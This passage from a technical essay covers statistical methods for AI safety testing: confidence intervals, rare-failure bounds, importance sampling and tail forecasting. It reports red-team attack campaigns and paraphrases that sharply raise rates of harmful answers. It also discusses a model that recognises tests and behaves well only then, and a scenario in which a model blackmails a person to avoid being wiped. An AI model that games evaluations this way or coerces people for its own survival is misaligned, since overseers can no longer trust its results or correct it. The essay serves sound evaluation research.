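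The comparison favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, so the interval's average coverage is 95% by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues instead drew the rates from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests but generally covered the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is less dangerous than one that is too narrow.

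They also simulated questions in clusters, where neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that includes the clusters did. In that model, each family has its own success rate θ_t, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

The number *d* measures how similar the families are, and the model estimates it from the data along with θ. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar model for combining scores from several tasks, in which prior information reduces the noise from tasks with few questions.

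Anglin adapts the Wilson interval instead, replacing *n* with the effective sample size and adding a factor for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from only a few families. With 20 families, that factor reduces the 33 effective prompts to 29. In a simulation with 5 to 50 people who each contributed about 30 texts, intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true rate only about 65% of the time, while the adjusted intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

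Researchers disagree about the best method for comparing two models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate, based on simulated tests of 15 to 100 items. For differences between two models on the same items, a formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false alarms than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. The formula adds one imaginary item that only the first model fails and one that only the second fails. In the retraining example, this raises the number of prompts that only the old version fails from four to five, the number that only the new version fails from zero to one, and the total from 200 to 202. The interval for the improvement, still ignoring families, then runs from −0.4 to 4.3 points, so it includes zero, which the ordinary paired interval narrowly excluded.

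### What a bootstrap has to resample

A bootstrap draws new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores as the interval. It needs no formula for the standard error, but it has to draw the units that the tester regards as independent. In the example, drawing single answers gives an interval of about 2% to 4%, drawing prompts gives 1% to 5.5%, and drawing whole families gives 0% to 9%.

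Drawing families is the right choice for a claim about families in general, but even this interval is unreliable. Each new dataset contains the failing family zero times, once, twice or more, so its failure rate can only be 0%, 3%, 6% and so on. More than a third of the datasets have no failures, so the interval includes a rate of zero, which the 30 observed failures rule out.

A hierarchical bootstrap draws families first and then draws prompts within each one. In the example, this raises the upper end of the interval to about 10%. Anglin compared drawing only people with drawing people and then texts, after adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure to keep the interval from shrinking to almost no width when nearly all results are the same. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the interval contained the true rate 91.7% of the time when only people were drawn and 94.7%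 of the time when texts were drawn too. With about three texts per person, drawing only people was enough, and the hierarchical intervals were too wide.

| Method, with families as the unit | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal, clustered standard error | −2.7% to 8.7% |
| Bootstrap of families | 0% to 9% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model | about 0.5% to 14% |
| Wilson with Anglin's adjustments | 0.5% to 16.4% |

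The last two methods give similar results despite resting on different assumptions. With both, the upper end of the interval is far above the 4.1% obtained by treating all answers as independent. Both results are somewhat uncertain, because the estimate of the variance between families depends entirely on one family, a more extreme case than Anglin simulated.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, because nearly all versions gave intervals that contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. One complicated score is F1, which combines the share of harmful answers a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For F1, Anglin recommends a bootstrap with imaginary observations, while Bowyer and colleagues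 prefer a Bayesian interval.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice of unit depends on what the score is supposed to describe, and NIST made this the starting point of its report AI 800-3 in February 2026. The estimate can be the same for benchmark accuracy (on the exact questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions), but the interval can't. For independent questions, Miller's variance formula from the first section applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the variance across questions drops out:

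variance for benchmark accuracy = (average σ² / K) / n.

Differences in difficulty between questions add no uncertainty if the questions are treated as fixed. With 100 questions, four answers to each and success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points for benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed, and 3.5 points for generalized accuracy, which does not.

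According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, evaluators often report a single accuracy without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that one model beat another on this test without having shown that it is better at such questions in general.

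In the running example, the five answers to each prompt always agreed, so the estimated σ² is zero and the benchmark interval shrinks to the single value 3%. That is too narrow even for these 200 prompts, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five times in a row.

### What a mixed model adds and assumes

NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. Like Messing's model of judges and wordings, it treats some factors as fixed and others as random, and the random effects usually follow a normal distribution. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) traces the method back to genetics and describes how link functions extend it to yes-or-no outcomes. For the running example, such a model could be

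log[ p / (1 − p) ] = μ + f_c + u_i,

where *p* is the chance that prompt *i* in family *c* fails, μ is the overall level, and f_c and u_i are random effects for the family and the prompt. The left side is the log-odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1. From the data, the model estimates μ and how much families and prompts vary. It can then predict the average failure rate for new prompts from new families.

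NIST tried this approach on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, with narrower intervals. It also estimated how difficult each question was for the models. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty.

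The mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, results for each question were more consistent, but performance varied more between questions. If these were safety tests, the results on the table task would be closer to those of Model B from the first section, which always fails on the same requests, and the results on the fallacy task would be closer to those of Model A.

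The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, although NIST notes that a mixed model offers some ways to check them. For rare failures, the doubtful assumption is that the random effects are normally distributed. In the running example, 194 prompts never failed and six always did, which doesn't look like a single normal distribution. Arawjo adds that mixed models are hard to fit to small samples. NIST's results come from accuracy benchmarks on which both right and wrong answers are common, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs when only one family in 20 has any failures.

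Converting a mixed model's μ directly into a percentage gives the failure rate of the typical prompt, which can be far below the average failure rate that a safety report needs. If the log-odds of failure average −5 across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, the typical prompt fails 0.7% of the time, but the average failure rate is about 7.6% because a minority of prompts fail often.

### Stopping when the result looks good

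All the intervals so far assume that the tester fixed the size of the test in advance. Suppose a developer wants to report a failure rate of 3% or less for a model whose true rate is 5%. The developer sends independent prompts in batches of 100, checks the overall rate after each batch, and stops as soon as it is 3% or lower, or after five batches. The developer will get a rate of 3% or less about 30% of the time. If the developer always ran all 500 prompts, this would happen about 2% of the time.

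Repeated checking also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. If a tester computes a 95% interval after each of five equal batches, the chance that at least one of the five misses the true value is about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials. The tester sets the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold than usual at every check. Pocock's version uses the same threshold each time. For five checks, that threshold is 2.41 instead of 1.96, which makes each interval 23% wider and brings the chance of at least one miss back to 5%.

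In return, the tester can stop early. Arviv and colleagues applied the method to 206 leaderboard models that process images and text. Stopping once the interval extended no more than 2.5 points on either side of the estimate saved 80% of the cost. A tester can also stop when the score is clearly above or below a required level, or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. Their method assumes independent observations and an approximately normal test statistic. For rare failures, the normal approximation is least accurate in the first batches, when stopping would save the most.

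Other methods do not need a schedule. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The tester can check the results after every answer and stop for any reason. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) tests models that read financial charts using a related method, an e-process, which works like a bet against the claim that the tester hopes to reject. The paper notes that this method stays valid even if the tester stops because "the budget ran out".

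A simple e-process can show that a failure rate is below 5%. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 after every pass and by 0.02/0.05 after every failure. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 0.98/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.02/0.05 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and at higher rates it tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore reject the claim that the rate is 5% or more if the stake reaches 20. One failure cancels the growth from 29 or 30 passes. If the true rate is 2%, the stake takes about 250 answers on average to reach 20, and if it is 3%, more than 1,000.

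Confidence sequences can be wide. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one that extends

r_n = √( log(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

on either side of the observed rate, where δ is the accepted risk of error. (At rates near 50%, this shrinks slightly too fast to hold forever, but it leaves ample room at low rates.) With 1,000 answers and a δ of 5%, r_n is 5.5 points. The same type of bound for a single look is 4.3 points, and the normal interval at a 3% failure rate extends only 1.1. Most of the extra width therefore comes from a bound that has to work for any failure rate, and only a little from the freedom to stop.

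None of these methods removes the dependence between prompts in the same family. If the tester in the running example goes through the families in random order and stops after ten, the tester has a 50% chance of never reaching the family that fails. For a claim about families in general, each bet should concern a whole family. Even 20 families without failures would then raise the stake only to 1.9.

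### Many comparisons at once

Comparing eight models in pairs takes 28 tests. If all the models were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 76%. The tests are not independent, because each model appears in seven of them, but the chance of a false alarm is still far above 5%. The number of pairs grows quickly. Arawjo mentions a grid of eight models and five prompts, which allows 780 comparisons.

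Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For 28 pairs, each interval then extends 3.12 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. Šidák's version, which Arawjo recommends for intervals, is almost the same. For p-values, less wasteful methods exist:

- Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/28, the next with 5%/27 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. *QFrBLiMa* uses it for its 28 comparisons of eight language models.
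- Shaffer's method also uses logic. If models A and B differ, C can't be equal to both of them. With three models, once the smallest p-value has passed at 5%/3, the other two need only pass at 5%.
- The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to see how large the largest difference tends to be by chance. It takes account of the correlation between comparisons, and Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 items.

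Whether a safety claim needs a correction for multiple testing depends on its form. If a developer tests 20 changes to a model and announces the one that lowered the failure rate, the claim needs the correction, because any of the 20 could have appeared to work by luck. A developer who claims that the failure rate is below 5% in each of 20 families doesn't need one, provided that each family passes its own test at the 5% significance level. If one family's true rate is 5% or higher, the developer can wrongly make the claim only if that family passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

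The tester also needs a correction when picking the worst result after seeing the data. In the running example, six of the ten prompts in one family failed. The Wilson interval for that family is 31% to 83%, which widens to 21% to 89% with Šidák's correction for 20 families. The average failure rate therefore remains very uncertain, but the test shows beyond reasonable doubt that the model often fails on this family of requests.

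## Bounds on rare failures

A test that finds no failures only rules out failure rates high enough that the test would almost certainly have found one. Lower rates can still matter when a model is used heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. A failure that occurs once in a million messages would then occur more than 2,500 times a day.

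### The exact bound when nothing fails

Suppose each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls as *p* rises. At the rate where it reaches 5%, a clean result would happen only one time in twenty, so the tester can exclude all higher rates with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives np ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

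| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a model that refuses all of them could still fail as often as once in 174 prompts. Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure, more than any of the eight test suites Kaur examined contains. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 520 prompts would find no failures 59% of the time.

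*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that splits the 5% between the two ends of the interval, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 in the formula. This raises the bound for 520 trials from 0.57% to 0.71%, and a bound of 0.1% then takes 3,688 trials. Both versions assume that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 80% of them, the 0.57% bound becomes 0.72%.

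The rule of three comes from medicine, where doctors needed to estimate the risk of complications that no patient had yet had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to 1983 and extends the rule to many kinds of failure. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 answers for 50 kinds of failure and finds only five of them. The plain rule bounds the rate of any one missing kind, chosen in advance, at 0.3%. To bound all the missing kinds at once, the tester uses log(*M*/0.05)/*n*, where *M* is the number of kinds and *n* is the number of answers, which gives 0.69%. *M* has to be 50 rather than 45 because the data determined which 45 kinds were missing. If the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful bound of this type can be fixed before seeing the data.

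### What counts as a trial

The formula requires independent trials of whatever the claim is about. Nazeri and colleagues apply it to repeated samples of one fixed prompt. Each answer is a new draw from the same distribution, so the bound is valid for that prompt, but it does not apply to other prompts.

Model B from the first section always complies with a tenth of all harmful requests and always refuses the rest. If a tester picks one request at random and samples 3,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that all are refusals. The tester could then report a failure rate of at most 0.1% for a model whose true rate is 10%. Sampling 100 answers to each of 30 requests also gives 3,000 answers, but if all are refusals, the correct bound for the pool of requests is the one for 30 trials, 9.5%.

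This bound holds for any model. If a prompt fails with probability *x*, the chance that *K* answers to it are all clean is (1 − x)^K, which is at most 1 − x. The chance of a clean test on *n* random prompts is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, where *p* is the average failure rate. The chance equals (1 − p)^n for a model like B, where every *x* is 0 or 1, so repeated answers can't tighten the bound without further assumptions.

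Sampling each prompt repeatedly does help bound the share of prompts that fail often. If 520 prompts each give one clean answer, up to 11.5% of all prompts could still have a failure rate of 5% or more. If each gives 100 clean answers, that limit falls to 0.58%, because a prompt with a 5% failure rate would give 100 clean answers in a row less than 1% of the time.

Similar prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. Kaur recommends a clustered model much like that of Bowyer and colleagues. For 500 clean prompts in 20 families of 25, it gives these bounds:

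| Correlation between outcomes within a family | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 (all prompts in a family pass or fail together) | 13.9% |

If a test produces no failures, the tester can't use it to estimate the correlation and so can't tell which row applies. The tester has to use an estimate from earlier models or assume a cautious value.

Human attackers often adapt each prompt to the model's last answer. Because these prompts depend on each other, Kaur counts the whole attack as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial would need a new attacker or a fresh start.

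The prompts also have to come from the population that the claim describes. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But without an argument connecting the two populations, finding no failures on a benchmark doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

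### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose a developer claims to have halved a model's failure rate, from *p* to *p*/2. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For a clean test and for a test with exactly one failure, it is

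L₀ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n

L₁ = 2 × [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^(n−1).

The factor of 2 appears because a failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and a *p* of 0.1%, L₀ is 0.77 and L₁ is 1.54. A 50% prior probability of the higher rate therefore falls to 44% after a test with no failures, or rises to 61% after a test with one.

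Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The table gives the results of Kaur's formulas for 520 prompts and also shows which hypothesis each result favours.

| Rates compared | Clean test | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.75 bits for the lower rate | 0.25 bits for the higher rate |
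| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

A clean test and a single failure carry equal evidence when *p* is about 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate and weaker above it. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks, noting that at a rate of 1% a clean test carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure.

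That comparison is less striking than it sounds. At 1%, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. One failure counts against the model only if *p* is below about 0.27%. A clean test is therefore stronger evidence for the model than one failure is against it only in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

Kaur's broader point is better supported. Benchmarks of ordinary size can support claims about common failures, but claims about rare catastrophic ones need other evidence. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1%, 46,049 at 0.01%, and 460,514 at 0.001%. A clean test also can't rule out that a model is capable of a harmful output, though one reproducible failure is enough to show that it is.

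Skilled attackers can provide evidence much faster than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed campaign gives 3.17 bits in favour of safety, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of the safe models, a failure gives only 0.58 bits. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires its success rates against both unsafe and safe models.

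All these figures assume independent trials. For the 500 prompts in 20 families, a correlation of 0.1 within families cuts the evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% from 3.6 bits to 1.8. The loss is greater if the model can recognise a test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well throughout. A clean result then has a probability of at least 50% even if the model is dangerous, so it can raise the odds that the model is safe by at most a factor of two, however many prompts are used. Kaur treats such strategic behaviour as a limit on the total evidence from all the answers.

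### Ten thousand answers to each request

With enough samples, failures do appear. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to bypass the safeguards. They compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy sample | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
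|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples on average has a 63% chance of being included. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

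A search this long is very sensitive to judge error. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the chance that it flags at least one of 10,000 harmless answers is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would then appear to fail on 63% of requests, almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues use a fine-tuned language model as the judge and count an answer as harmful only if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1. They name judge error as a limitation but do not report the judge's false-positive rate.

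If the judge had raised one false alarm per 10,000 answers on every request, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B would also have reached about 63%, but they stayed far below that. If the judge made the same errors on every model's answers, false alarms could affect at most 17.9% of requests, so most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% would be real. But Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models, so this argument isn't conclusive.

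Human readers could settle the question with moderate effort by reading the flagged answers for requests with only one or two flags and counting how many of those requests belong in the total. Each model gave 3.13 million answers, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce only about 313 false alarms per model.

### Importance sampling

Ordinary sampling is very inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million answers. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that fails more often, called the proposal, and corrects for the difference between the two models. The proposal here is an altered copy of the model under test.

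Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(y) the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The tester samples *N* answers from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ p(y_i) / q(y_i) ] × h(y_i).

An answer's weight is p/q, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal produces an answer 5,000 times as often as the original model does, each appearance has a weight of 1/5,000.

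The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. Each answer *y* appears with probability q(y) and contributes [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y), so the average contribution is the sum of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y) over all answers. The q's cancel and leave the sum of p(y) × h(y), which is the original model's failure rate. This works only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

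Suppose the original model gives harmful answers of kind A eight times in 100,000 and of kind B twice in 100,000, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. If the proposal gives A 40% of the time and B 10% of the time, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. A hundred samples from the proposal then give the same relative precision as a million from the original model.

Suppose the proposal still gives A 40% of the time but B only once in a million, so B's weight is 20. In 999 of every 1,000 tests with 1,000 samples each, B never appears and the estimate is about 8 in 100,000. The normal 95% interval then runs from roughly 7.4 to 8.6 in 100,000, which excludes the true value of 10. In the remaining test, B appears once and the estimate is about 2%. These results average out to the correct rate, so the method is unbiased, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get an answer that is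 too low and looks precise. If the model gave B far more often than A, the estimate could be too low by orders of magnitude.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that separates the two sources of error. If μ is the true failure rate and *r* the proposal's failure rate, then

variance = (μ²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The first term is large if the proposal seldom fails. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of failures differs between the proposal and the original model. In the good example, *r* is 0.5 and χ² is zero, so the bracket equals 1. In the bad example, the proposal fails 40% of the time, but χ² is about 16,000, so the bracket is about 40,000. The bracket for ordinary sampling is 10,000, so the proposal is four times less efficient than sampling the original model.

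The observed weights can't reveal this problem. In nearly every test with the bad proposal, all harmful answers have the same weight, which looks ideal. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot guarantee that the proposal covers failures that never appeared. Long answers increase the risk, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% at each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 50.

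Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 samples from their proposal with 10,000 ordinary samples for each request. Most estimates agreed, and the researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and it is imprecise for requests that rarely produce them. A single harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Where the two methods agree, the results are unlikely to be explained by plain refusals that the judge flagged by mistake, because a proposal that refuses less often would tend to miss those refusals.

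For rarer events, Yang and colleagues built tests in which they could calculate the true probability independently. The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates were within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to show that a rate is just below a legal or technical limit. The events were easy to verify, such as the appearance of particular tokens, so the results may not carry over to harmful advice, which a model can phrase in many ways.

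Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, without a proposal distribution. Their method pauses at intervals to copy some unfinished answers and drop others. The copies share the weight of their group, so the total probability stays the same and the estimate is unbiased however the software chooses what to copy, although a poor choice makes it noisy. A tester who later changes the definition of a failure can reuse the same samples, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss the new kind of failure.

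Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound with no sampling error. They search for harmful answers to one prompt and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. The true failure rate can't be below this sum if the judge is right about each answer. Such a bound can refute a claim that a failure is rarer than some limit, but it can't support one, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. Like importance sampling, it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which outside testers often lack.

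### Rewording a request

A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none intended to defeat the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% to 45%.

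The highest of 25 noisy estimates is too high on average, but Angell and colleagues also sampled the original models directly. For 100 requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

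These are fresh answers, so selection can't have inflated the failure rates. Judge error is also a much weaker explanation here than in the search with 10,000 answers, because a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag only about 1% of harmless requests after 100 answers each. A model can therefore pass on thousands of samples of one wording and still fail often on a paraphrase that an ordinary user might type.

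### Forecasting the worst query

A developer can also use the failure probabilities of tested queries to predict how bad the worst query in deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. This can be informative even if no sampled answer is harmful, because for a specific harmful answer the model's token probabilities give *p* directly. They turn it into a score,

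ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. If the line stays straight, it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

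| Riskiest query in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail gives a straight line on this scale.

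Tests of the method used queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. In a smaller experiment that estimated the probabilities from sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

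Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their forecasts have no confidence intervals. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how such forecasts can be wrong. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high, while a curved tail can make it too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test happens to lack. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary queries, so the forecast is too low.

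Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as large.

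Angell and colleagues also used their importance sampling estimates to predict the failure probability of the riskiest unseen query. If *F* is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F^n. The predictions worked well when they randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. But this split would nearly always put paraphrases of the same request in both sets, so the result is weak evidence about new requests. The method also gives zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest one tested if *F* is taken directly from the test data.

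The rule of three makes no assumption about the shape of the tail, but its bounds are much looser. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a model that is likely to comply with one harmful prompt in a hundred million. A test of one million prompts would most likely include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30,000 failures in that deployment. A forecast from the highest scores could come much closer to the true number, but it could also miss the failures completely if the hundred dangerous prompts are of a kind absent from the test.

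## Confidence intervals for an explanation

A tester can calculate a confidence interval for a failure rate because it is a share of events that can be counted. To do the same for an explanation such as "The model blackmailed him because it wanted to survive", the tester first has to restate it as a number, usually how much the behaviour would change without the supposed cause, and then measure that change in enough cases to know the margin of error.

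### From a reason to a quantity

The restated claim needs a cause that the researcher can remove, an outcome to count and a population of cases to average over.

| Explanation | Quantity to estimate |
|---|---|
| Statements about survival caused the blackmail | Blackmail rate after such a statement, minus the rate when the idea never appears |
| The phrase "in a story" caused the harmful answer | Rate of harmful answers with the phrase, minus the rate without it |
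| This circuit produces the behaviour | Share of new prompts on which the circuit and the full model give the same answer |
| This connection belongs to the circuit | Share of equally good datasets on which the search selects it |

Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes investigations that each produce an open-ended explanation and claims that specific edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. The company does not treat the explanation as ground truth, because a language model wrote it. It tests each claim by running the edit and evaluates only these measured outcomes. If the model under investigation samples its answers, each edit needs many runs.

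The Alignment Forum post *Why did my model do that* also rates careful edits as by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive, but warns that it is hard to know what an edit changed. In the blackmail scenario, deleting the emails about the wipe removes the threat to the model, the five o'clock deadline, and the information that only one man can stop the wipe. A confidence interval for the effect of this edit would describe the combined effect of removing all three.

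### Scenarios, traces and rollouts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much statements about survival raise the blackmail rate. The effect may differ between scenarios and, within a scenario, between traces, and each rollout adds noise. With *S* scenarios, *T* traces per scenario and *R* pairs of rollouts per trace (one with the statement and one without), the variance of the average effect is

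σ²_scenario/S + σ²_trace/(ST) + σ²_rollout/(STR).

In the table, the effect has an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points between scenarios and 15 points between traces. The assumed blackmail rate is near 50%, so the difference within one pair of rollouts has a standard deviation of 71 points.

| Scenarios | Traces per scenario | Pairs per trace | Standard error, these scenarios only | Standard error, all similar scenarios |
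|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 3.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 10.6 points |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 1.9 points | 10.2 points |
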